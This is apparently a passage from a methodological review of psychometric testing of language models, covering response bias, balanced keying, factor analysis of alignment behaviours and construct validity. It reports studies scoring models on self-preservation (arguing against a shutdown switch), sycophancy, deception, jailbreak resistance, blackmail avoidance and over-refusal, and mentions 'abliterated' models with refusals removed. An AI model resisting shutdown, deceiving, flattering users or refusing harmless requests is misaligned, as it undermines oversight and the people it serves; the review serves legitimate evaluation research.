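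This is strong evidence that response bias inflates the apparent reliability of one-sided instruments, but weaker evidence for the paper's further conclusion that reliability disappears once an instrument is fully balanced. In the invented example, alpha is 0.37 although two-thirds of the score variance comes from the trait, because the bias cancels in the total but still lowers the correlations between items. Alpha therefore understates reliability, most of all for short scales. A fairer test would correlate two halves of a scale, each with equal numbers of forward and reverse items.

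One of the behavioral tasks, Decisions from Description, also has a flaw that could make a model look biased. The position of the risky option varies with whether the gamble involves gains or losses, so a model that consistently avoids risk with gains and takes it with losses would appear to prefer one position.

### What the bias share leaves open

A bias share of 84% describes the differences between models, not the contents of one model's answers. If every model in a group had stable, high conscientiousness, with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and their biases had a standard deviation of 0.4, the bias share would still be 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 80%. Such a narrow range of traits is plausible because developers train assistants toward similar goals.

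If people kept their present biases but varied only about one-seventh as much in neuroticism, their bias share would be 84%, the same as the models'. Similarity among the models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because most of them also had larger biases than people do. Their trait estimates also clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which doesn't fit with strong shared traits but doesn't rule out moderate ones. Answering without regard to the content of the items also produces an estimate at the midpoint, because F and R are then equal.

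Misreading reversed statements produces the same result. A respondent with a trait value of 4.2 and no bias should give reverse-keyed items an average of 1.8. If it reads them as forward-keyed, it gives them 4.2 instead, and the formulas return a trait of 3.0 and a bias of 1.2, both wrong. If every respondent in a group did this, F and R would correlate perfectly, and the bias share would be 100% even though the respondents differed only in the trait.

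Meyer and colleagues tested one likely cause, that language models handle negation poorly. When they dropped reverse items containing a negation, the five correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. Reversals without an explicit "not" could still cause errors, but such errors can't explain the results on lottery tasks, where reversing an item just means moving the risky option.

Some models do misread reverse-keyed items. *Probable but Not Valid* tested Microsoft-Decision-1 in the role of 100 Lithuanian employees. The model is one of a new class that returns a probability for each answer instead of text. On the statement "I usually resist new ideas" it averaged 3.86, while people averaged 1.86. Across all reverse-keyed items its answers were 6.2 human standard deviations too high, but its answers to forward-keyed items were 0.85 too low, whereas a general habit of agreeing would have raised both.

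The same paper includes 47 text-generating models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than the proprietary models in the 56-model panel. In the median model, agreement with forward-keyed items was 1.20 standard deviations below the human level, and agreement with reverse-keyed items was 1.40 above it. These differences nearly cancel, and the median shift in the overall index of agreement was only +0.21. The main problem with these models, at least when they play employees, is that they distinguish too little between a statement and its opposite. Their answers in that role don't show how much the models differ from one another by default.

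An earlier version of the research incorrectly used F − R to measure acquiescence. F − R equals 2(θ − m), so it reflects the trait and excludes the bias.

### Individuality in word ratings

A different experiment found stable differences between models that a constant bias cannot explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models with 14 billion to 235 billion parameters to rate 107,083 words on 14 dimensions, including how positive, masculine, funny or concrete each word is. Each model rated each word five times per dimension at temperature 1, for about 74.9 million ratings in all.

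For each dimension, Kriegmair and Wulff split model j's k-th rating of word i into five parts:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean and τᵢ is the consensus about the word. The directional bias βⱼ is how much higher or lower a model rates words in general. The idiosyncrasy ιᵢⱼ is what remains of a model's rating of a word after removing the consensus and the model's bias, and eᵢⱼₖ is the variation between repetitions. The paper calls τᵢ "trait", but it is a property of the word, not the model's θ.

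For example, suppose the average masculinity rating is 4, the models rate "nurse" 1 point lower on average, and one model's ratings are 0.5 points above average across all words. That model's expected rating for "nurse" is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. If its five ratings average 2.5, its estimated idiosyncrasy for "nurse" is about 2.5 − 3.5 = −1.0, ignoring the noise that remains in an average of five.

Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, which leaves 51.0% for bias and repetition noise together. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without idiosyncrasy, the method never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to idiosyncrasy.

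A model's deviations were also related across dimensions. Kriegmair and Wulff used a model's deviations on 13 dimensions to predict its deviations on the remaining one, then repeated the prediction using another model's deviations. A model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as those of other models. With the unadjusted ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49, so removing the consensus and the bias made each model easier to distinguish from the others.

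These results don't contradict the Meyer study, because its equation has no term for a model's stable opinion of a single item. Such opinions count as noise and mostly average out over a scale of about 60 items. A model can thus have recognizable opinions about particular words and still differ little from other models in its average score on a trait.

Idiosyncrasy, as measured here, may also include a model's habit of using a wide or narrow part of the rating scale. Suppose one model rates three words 1, 3 and 5, and another rates them 2, 3 and 4. Both average 3, so they have the same directional bias, and both put the words in the same order. But the second model uses a narrower part of the scale, and the equation counts that difference as idiosyncrasy. A term for how widely each model spreads its ratings would separate this habit from the rest of the idiosyncrasy.

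Kriegmair and Wulff also used a single prompt for nearly every dimension. Repeating one prompt five times can't show whether an opinion would change if the prompt were reworded, so the 16.9% is an upper estimate of the idiosyncrasy that persists across prompts. They did not test whether the deviations predict anything a model does outside the rating task.

### What balancing can repair

Balanced keying removes a constant bias from the total score, even when the size of the bias is unknown. For a task with labeled options, researchers can balance the items by placing the risky or sycophantic option first in half of them. If a scale has unequal numbers of forward and reverse items, an explicit bias term removes the bias and also estimates its size.

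Neither method can separate trait from bias on a scale that has only forward items. A mean of 4.2 could reflect a trait of 4.2 and no bias, a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, or any other pair with the same sum. Using a bias estimate from another questionnaire is risky, since Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is more stable within an inventory than between self-reports and tasks.

The correction also assumes that the bias shifts every answer by the same amount, which fails near the ends of the scale. With a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1.0, the forward mean should be 5.5, but no answer can exceed 5. With a forward mean of 5 and a reverse mean of 2.5, the formulas give a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75.

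A balanced scale does not remove the effect of social desirability. If this effect shifts the answers of the model with a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0 toward agreeableness, its forward mean might rise from 4.2 to 4.8 and its reverse mean might fall from 3.8 to 3.2. The bias estimate would stay at 1.0, while the trait estimate would rise to 3.8.

Okada and colleagues studied this distortion by giving nine models 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs. Each pair combined two almost equally desirable statements about different traits, and the model indicated which described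 the persona better. With this format, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant.

The comparison somewhat favors the paired format. Scores based on its 30 answers are noisier than scores based on 60. Noise makes a shift harder to detect and lowers the effect size, which is the average shift divided by how much the shift varies between personas. The paired format also recovered the personas' intended profiles less accurately, although most correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher. The models were instructed to make a good impression, so the experiment shows how easily rating scores can move but doesn't measure how much desirability distorts them by default.

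Models may also have learned what a typical answer sheet looks like. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that a model trained on published inventories can reproduce profiles typical of the scientific literature. It could then agree with every forward item and reject every reverse one, and its bias estimate would be zero. Training data might also explain why the forward and reverse profiles in the 56-model study differed less for personality than for risk, since texts about personality tests are probably more common. The obvious remedy is to use new items that have not appeared online, but these also need balanced keying.

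## How many dimensions separate one model from another

Balanced keying improves the score on one trait at a time. Researchers who measure dozens of behaviors also want to know whether each reflects a separate disposition or whether a few dimensions account for most of the differences between models. If honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of oversight are strongly correlated across models, a developer could test some of them and predict the rest.

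### Components and factors

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per behavior. The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted sum of the standardized columns that varies most between models. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all earlier components. A behavior's loading on a component is its correlation with that component. The component's eigenvalue is the sum of its squared loadings, and dividing the eigenvalue by the number of behaviors gives the component's share of the total variance.

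Factor analysis instead uses the model xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ, with more than one θ if necessary. It assigns each behavior its own error, whereas PCA has no error term and absorbs some of that error into the component. The three extraversion items from the first example show the difference:

| Item | Factor loading | Component loading |
|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Start conversations | 0.60 | 0.77 |
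| Don't talk a lot (reversed) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Sum of squares | 1.49 | 1.98 |
| Share of variance | 50% | 66% |

Even unrelated columns correlate somewhat by chance, so the first component of a small table always looks important. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

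A component that passes this test still only summarizes the table. Suppose several developers train honesty and refusal by unconnected methods, and the best-funded developer does both most thoroughly. The two behaviors will load on one component, although making a model more honest would not change what it refuses.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to capabilities and found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 cognitive tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general capability factor that explained 66% of the variance among 591 models. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) cited both studies and looked for a similar general factor in alignment.

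### A general alignment factor

The study tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors. Many of the scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better-aligned behavior. The models' averages ranged from 2.92 to 4.66.

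The correlations between the 37 behaviors averaged 0.540, and 95.3% were positive. The first component had an eigenvalue of 22.28 and accounted for 60.2% of the variance, while the second accounted for 7.8%. Only the first exceeded the parallel-analysis threshold of 5.34. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, like general intelligence in people, and take the agreement between these indicators as a sign that the result is robust.

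However, these indicators are not independent, because alpha and the first component both largely reflect the high average correlation. With 37 behaviors, a mean correlation of 0.540 implies an alpha of (37 × 0.540)/(1 + 36 × 0.540) = 0.98 and a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 36 × 0.540 = 20.4, or 55% of the variance. A high alpha also doesn't establish a single dimension. Two uncorrelated sets of 18 behaviors would have a joint alpha of 0.94 if the behaviors within each set correlated at 0.6.

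Some of the 37 behaviors also overlap. The list includes both "privacy" and "privacy protection", and both "deception" and "strategic deception", which correlate at 0.932. Near-duplicates like these enlarge the first component.

Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, at −0.113. It is better described as unrelated to the general factor, because a correlation among 24 models has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Petrova and Burden interpret the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. Under their scoring, a model gets a 5 for supporting a switch that can shut it down and a 1 for arguing against it, so a negative loading would instead mean that models with higher general scores did slightly worse on self-preservation.

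### Capability

More capable models may score higher because they understand the scenarios better. Petrova and Burden compared the general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was available for 19 of the models, and found a correlation of 0.72. The two therefore share about 52% of their variance (0.72²), although with 19 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 78%.

This leaves open whether the remaining variance still forms a general factor. To find out, researchers would have to remove capability from each behavior and repeat the factor analysis on the partial correlations. For behaviors A and B and capability C, the partial correlation is

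r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Suppose both behaviors load 0.8 on the general factor, so they correlate at 0.64. If capability is related to them only through that factor, it correlates with each at 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58. Controlling for capability then gives a partial correlation of (0.64 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.46, so a weaker general factor would remain. The real result could differ because capability may affect some behaviors much more than others.

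*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of adjustment for benchmarks that test models as agents, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. After the adjustment, a model's score for not completing harmful tasks still correlated at 0.72 with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Both of these scores measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a narrower trait than general alignment. Models that scored higher on the knowledge tests tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44).

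Statistically adjusting for capability can also remove some of the effect of alignment training, because the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on alignment. Comparing models of equal size that differ in their safety training would be more informative. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses a similar contrast between safe models and "abliterated" ones, which are modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and examines model size separately. Ratings of cooperation with human misuse differed mainly between safe and abliterated models, whereas ratings of bizarre behavior differed with size but hardly at all with safety.

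### The same developers, the same training

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor could be an artifact of developers applying similar training to every objective. Their published averages are consistent with this. Developer identity accounts for about 85% of the variance in the models' overall scores, whereas randomly assigned developer labels would account for about 35%. All three Anthropic models are in the top four, and the three Mistral models are the bottom three. For estimating correlations, the 24 models provide only about as much information as ten independent ones, by the calculation used earlier for model families.

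The explanation for these correlations matters in practice because Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one property may transfer to others. If the correlations come from developers who train everything well or everything badly, that transfer may not occur. Training a model on one behavior and measuring the rest would test this.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, increased each of 24 traits one at a time in three open models, using system prompts, example answers, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The other traits shifted by about a quarter as much as the targeted one, and not always in the aligned direction. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models show less care for the user and comply more with harmful requests.

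Hunter and colleagues then treated the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as respondents and factor-analyzed 19 of the traits. They found three factors, which recurred in all three models:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness
- honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

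Self-preservation again stood apart, with loadings close to zero on all three factors.

This result doesn't directly refute a general factor between models, because a dimension that separates models need not appear among versions of a single model, as the example of refusals and warnings showed. Hunter and colleagues also subtracted the average shift that each method produced before the factor analysis, which would remove a general change common to all the runs. The number of factors is also uncertain. When they used only the 14 to 18 versions of each model that were fine-tuned to increase a trait, parallel analysis supported one or two factors. Still, the cooperation result is a clear counterexample to the idea that training one desirable behavior generally improves the others.

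### More behaviors than models

With only 37 behaviors and 24 models, Petrova and Burden could not run the standard checks of whether a sample is adequate for factor analysis, and they call for replication in a larger sample. Parallel analysis does rule out the simplest concern, that unrelated behaviors produced the first component by chance. Even if the 24 models were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the eigenvalue expected by chance would rise to about 9, still far below the first component's eigenvalue of 22.28.

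The individual loadings are much less certain. With 24 independent models, a correlation of 0.54 between two behaviors has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.77, so the loadings could change considerably in another sample. Parallel analysis is also a weak test for further dimensions here. The first component leaves only 14.7 of the total variance of 37, and a second component would need more than a third of that to reach the threshold of 5.34.

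Wang and colleagues show that a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, the better ones at recognizing harmless agent behavior seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. With 18 models and five variables, parallel analysis retained no components, and the researchers made no claim about latent factors.

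In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found more than one dimension. They used the two-parameter model to estimate θ for 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks, then factor-analyzed the estimates. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and what they call contextual harm. Some of their criteria supported keeping two factors and others three, so they consider only the finding of at least two factors robust.

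The clearest evidence against a single factor comes from over-refusal. Two benchmarks that score models on refusing harmful requests correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with one that scores them on answering harmless requests that look harmful. Petrova and Burden's list has no separate behavior for refusing too much, and their judge gives top marks only to responses that are both appropriate and helpful. Their general factor may therefore depend partly on which behaviors they chose and how they scored them. Researchers could test this by adding several over-refusal behaviors to the 37 and scoring caution separately from helpfulness.

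### One judge for every behavior

Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge for all 37 behaviors in Petrova and Burden's main analysis. A judge that likes a model's style overall might rate the model highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. If this effect accounted for 30% of the variance in every behavior's scores, two otherwise unrelated behaviors would correlate at 0.30.

Petrova and Burden found that the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human ratings on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's on about 450. The judge showed almost no bias toward other Claude models. These checks support its overall ranking of conversations, but they don't show whether the 37 behaviors would correlate as strongly with each other under another judge.

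The judge also agreed with people more about verdicts than about the reasons for them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with human raters was 0.69 for the good behaviors in each conversation but only 0.11 for the bad ones. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but so could vaguely worded criteria. People show halo effects too, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that language models show more of it than trained people when grading essays, though it describes the question as unresolved.

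In the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed, scoring methods seem to have shaped the factors. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, other trained models scored the two in the truthfulness group, and a search for set phrases scored the two in the contextual-harm group. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, yet each was grouped with a benchmark that used a similar scoring method rather than with the refusal benchmarks. If different methods can split one trait into several factors, a single method might also merge several traits into one factor.

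To test for halo, researchers could assign different judges to different behaviors and correlate only scores from different judges. This would remove halo specific to one judge, but not a bias shared by all language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found such a bias. Its language-model judges' ratings of a model's behavior agreed with the model's description of itself, given on a questionnaire written for models, in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. At least some of the scores should therefore come from people.

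### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

*The Pinocchio Dimension* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, May 2026) also found one dominant dimension, in a study of models' self-reports. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, morality and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a PCA on the resulting table. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%.

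Plisiecki and colleagues believe that this dimension reflects how far a model presents itself as having inner experience, such as feelings, mental images and an inner voice. They do not claim that high-scoring models have such experience. To test the interpretation, they asked the models to answer again as a typical person would. For each item, they then divided the variance of the models' ordinary answers by the variance of their simulated answers. The ratio was 13.5 for "I can close my eyes and easily picture a scene that I have experienced", so the models' answers varied far more when they described themselves than when they described a typical person. Items with higher ratios tended to lose more of their loading when models simulated a person, but the correlation was weak, at −0.215.

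Other interpretations also fit the items. Many of the items most strongly associated with the dimension describe distress and are unflattering to endorse, such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with distress and note that the items at the two ends of the dimension mix experience with behavior and evaluation.

Response bias may also contribute. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on which 1 conventionally means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that format, a model that agrees with most statements would give low numbers on this questionnaire and high numbers on many others. That would explain why models that report overwhelming emotions also seem to deny getting "worked up" about unpleasant events. Plisiecki and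 colleagues reject general agreement bias because the effect is concentrated in items with high variance ratios. A stronger test would code all answers so that higher numbers mean agreement, estimate the bias from items with opposite meanings, and repeat the PCA with that bias removed.

The study has no human respondents, so it can't show whether the same dimension would dominate among people. The simulated answers are a poor substitute because every model was imitating the same typical person. Those answers had about 61% less variance than the models' ordinary answers. A comparison would need the same analysis of people who had completed all 45 questionnaires. Other studies, discussed later, find that human factor structures often do not appear in models.

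Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the dimension comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, are nearly 12 units apart on a scale where the most extreme models are about 19 apart. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training reduced models' resemblance to people in every domain it examined. That finding makes the explanation plausible, but the study did not measure the questionnaire dimension.

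### Whether the two general factors are the same

The general alignment factor and the questionnaire dimension are probably different. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about as far apart on the questionnaire dimension as the two GPT-5.4 models, but their average alignment scores are almost equal, at 3.59 and 3.66. Mistral models and Alibaba's Qwen models both score below average on alignment, but the Mistral models tend to claim inner experience while the Qwen models tend to deny it.

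About a dozen models appear in both studies, so researchers could correlate the two sets of scores. But with 12 models, only a correlation above 0.58 would be statistically significant, so researchers could easily miss a moderate relationship. A convincing test would require giving the scenarios and the questionnaires to the same large group of models.

The two dimensions could still have a common cause in post-training. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on various traits, it tended to drift back toward its state before post-training, whichever trait they targeted. On average, it became more likely to claim sentience, showed less care for the user and refused fewer harmful requests. Post-training may therefore affect both a model's claims about its experience and how safely it behaves, even if the two vary separately between developers.

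## Construct validity: whether there is a trait for the score to measure

Factor analysis shows which behaviors vary together across models, but researchers have to name the dimensions they find, and the names may be wrong. Whether a name fits is a question of construct validity. A more basic question for language models is whether they have a trait for the score to reflect.

### Three accounts of validity

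The textbook definition, which dates from 1927, is that a test is valid if it measures what it should. This is hard to check when nobody can observe the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl took up the problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after an American Psychological Association committee found that it needed to distinguish four types of validity. Their solution is to check scores against a nomological network, a set of relations that theory leads researchers to expect. For example, a sycophancy score should be higher for models that abandon correct answers when a user objects, and unrelated to how well a model translates French.

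On this account, the word "sycophancy" gets its meaning from its place in the network and need not refer to anything real inside a model. Borsboom objects in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that psychological theories are too vague for this purpose, and calls them "nomological sketchwork". Even in people, few researchers test such a network quantitatively. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular human measures is therefore unknown. When a model's answers to a questionnaire make no sense, the problem may lie partly in the questionnaire.

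In 1989 the American psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. An interpretation is valid to the extent that the evidence justifies it. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists five kinds of evidence from this tradition. For a questionnaire on caution, they would be:

- content: the items cover the various situations in which caution matters
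- response processes: models reach their answers by something like weighing risks
- internal structure: the items correlate with one another as the theory predicts
- relations to other variables: the scores go with cautious behavior and not with unrelated abilities
- consequences: using the scores, for instance to choose which model to release, has acceptable effects

A score on a questionnaire that works for people could mean something different when a language model answers it, so interpreting the model's score requires a new argument for what it measures.

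Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, return to the textbook definition of validity and make it causal. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, points out that no test can be valid in this sense unless some version of scientific realism is true.

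Borsboom argues in his dissertation that correlation cannot define measurement, because everything correlates with everything else to some extent. For example, Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor correlated strongly with an index of capability. If correlation were enough for validity, the capability index would be a fairly valid test of alignment. On the causal account it is not, because nobody thinks alignment produces the capability scores.

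The causal account also makes validity a yes-or-no matter, separate from accuracy. A bathroom scale with a random error of two kilograms still measures weight. Lin takes the more common position that reliability limits validity. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its scores cannot be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with any criterion. The two positions are compatible because the causal account concerns what produces a score, while Lin's limit concerns how closely the score can track something else.

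### The argument for trait scores

The causal account turns the claim that a test measures a trait in language models into an argument with three premises:

1. Models have the attribute.
2. They have different amounts of it.
3. These differences produce differences in their answers.

Whether models have the attribute depends on its definition. Lin argues that anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can affect, and nobody has established these features for current language models. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (2026) holds that models lack internal states and show at most "personality expression", a statistical regularity in their output. Researchers usually respond by defining the attribute more modestly. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin require only statistically detectable regularities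 across controlled contexts. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which keep a concept's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. Anxiety might then be defined as a pattern of hesitation, negative language and expressions of uncertainty.

Under the modest definition, "caution" is just a name for the fact that a model turns down many gambles, so it can't explain why the model turns them down. An explanation would need a cause, such as a state of the network that affects many different choices. Networks do have internal states, since they compute intermediate values, called activations, every time they answer, but it is uncertain whether a common state affects the answers to different items. A developer could train a model to avoid gambles and, separately, to refuse medical questions, and "caution" would then name two unrelated habits.

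It is hard to show with questionnaires that models differ in the attribute. In the 56-model study by Meyer and colleagues, response bias accounted for most of the variance between models and the traits for little of it. But models that do differ in a trait can still get similar scores if the questionnaire's ceiling is too low. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading however hot the water is. If every model scores near the top of an agreeableness scale, more demanding items might separate them. Petrova and Burden's pressure scenarios, for example, separated models clearly on aligned behavior.

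Even if models differ in caution, something else may produce the differences in their scores. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) notes that a model's answers could come from self-reflection, complex language processing without awareness, or chance. Lin describes a test of moral dilemmas in which relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Researchers can rule out such causes by combining every item with every label, order and wording. However, this supports the causal premise only indirectly, because an unknown cause may remain. Changing the attribute and checking whether the score changes with it would support the premise more directly.

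### Scores that only summarize behavior

A score can be useful even if all three premises are false. A cost-of-living index summarizes prices but does not cause them. Borsboom and Molenaar include models of this kind, in which the construct is a common effect of the observed variables, among the alternatives to latent-variable models. Borsboom (2006) criticizes personality researchers who treat principal components as biological causes of behavior, because a component is calculated from the answers. The same criticism applies to treating the large first components in studies of alignment and of models' self-reports as causes.

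A developer can infer less from a score that only summarizes behavior on a test than from one that measures a trait. Suppose model A gives in to 40% of mistaken users on medical questions and to none on arithmetic, while model B gives in to 20% on both. If the test has equal numbers of medical and arithmetic questions, both models have a sycophancy index of 20%. The index is an accurate summary of how often each model gave in on this test, but it is no reason to expect similar behavior on legal questions or to think that training against sycophancy in medicine would reduce it elsewhere.

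Borsboom and Molenaar also describe the construct as a universe of behaviors from which the items are a sample, as generalizability theory does. A score of 20% then estimates how often a model would give in across the situations in that universe, whether or not the behaviors have a common cause. That estimate is enough for many decisions about releasing a model.

Another possibility is that the behaviors influence one another. This happens when a model answers a whole questionnaire in one chat, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Lin warns that the resulting consistency can be a property of the conversation, in which case it is not evidence of an underlying trait.

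### Memorized answers, roles, retraining and missing bodies

The same test can be valid on one of the three accounts and invalid on another. Suppose models have memorized a published extraversion questionnaire and its typical answer patterns. Their answers may correlate with each other and with other published scales just as people's do, so the nomological network could look excellent. But making a model more or less sociable would not change its answers, so the test is invalid on the causal account. Under Messick's approach, evidence about content and response processes can also reveal the problem. Rewording the items is a practical check, since Lin reports that models' consistency on familiar inventories can disappear when the phrasing is unfamiliar.

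A model told to act introverted is harder to judge. If its extraversion score falls from 3.8 to 1.9, the instruction caused the drop, but it could have done so in two ways. It may have made the model reserved in every conversation, including the one with the questionnaire, in which case the questionnaire measures the extraversion of the model and prompt together. Or the model may have answered items such as "Am the life of the party" as an introvert would, while remaining as chatty as before in other conversations. Only behavior outside the questionnaire can distinguish these explanations.

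The model may also infer more than the instruction states. Lin describes an experiment in which a model was given a product price of $8 instead of $5. The model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, so its simulated demand at first rose with the price. Similarly, a model told to be introverted may answer as a character who is also anxious, which would raise its neuroticism score even though the instruction didn't mention neuroticism.

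Fine-tuning toward caution provides better evidence. If a developer trains a model to choose safe investments and the model then scores higher on new items about travel and health, the training has probably changed a general disposition. The training could also have taught the model to favor low numbers or the word "safe", so the items need balanced keying and varied wording. Hunter and colleagues showed in experiments that fine-tuning changes more than the targeted trait.

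An item such as "I have trouble falling asleep" only makes sense for a respondent with a body. A model that agrees with it cannot be reporting actual trouble sleeping, so the item does not measure anxiety in the way it does for people. But if models differ in how readily they describe themselves as human, and this difference causes their answers, the item is a valid measure of that tendency on the causal account of validity.

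### Two personality tests and 50 biographies

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most thorough attempts to validate a personality test for models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as "A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models". It covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

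The researchers gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression and creativity. To create variation, they combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response scale, which gave 1,250 profiles. One biography mentions gardening, photography, travel and baking pies. They instructed the model to answer to match the biography, and recorded the answer option with the highest probability. They presented every item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

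Convergent validity means that different tests of the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits agree much less. Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each of the five IPIP-NEO scales with each of the five BFI scales. The five correlations between matching scales, such as extraversion with extraversion, should be high, and the other 20 should be low. The researchers required the matching correlations to average at least 0.60, and that average to exceed the average size of the other correlations by at least 0.40.

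| Model | Cronbach's alpha (IPIP-NEO) | Matching scales | Other scales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
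| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

(The gaps come from unrounded correlations.)

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, failed in every family. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo had high alphas but failed because its gap was only 0.28, which shows that reliability isn't enough to establish validity. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini are too close to the threshold for a clear verdict. The study's summary gives their gaps as 0.39 and 0.38, which fail, while its detailed results give 0.42 and 0.43, which pass.

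PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55 for conscientiousness but scored above 0.99 on McDonald's omega, an index of how strongly the items reflect a single factor. Response bias could explain both figures. If a model's answers to all items rise and fall together regardless of content, the items form a strong factor, but reverse-scoring makes the reverse items move opposite to the forward ones, which pulls alpha below zero.

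Even the best models separated the traits imperfectly. The Big Five correlate only weakly with one another in people, but in GPT-4o, scales for different traits correlated at an average of 0.42. If a single tendency common to all five traits caused those correlations, it would also account for nearly half (0.42/0.90) of the agreement between matching scales. One possible source of such a tendency is how likable the character in the biography seems.

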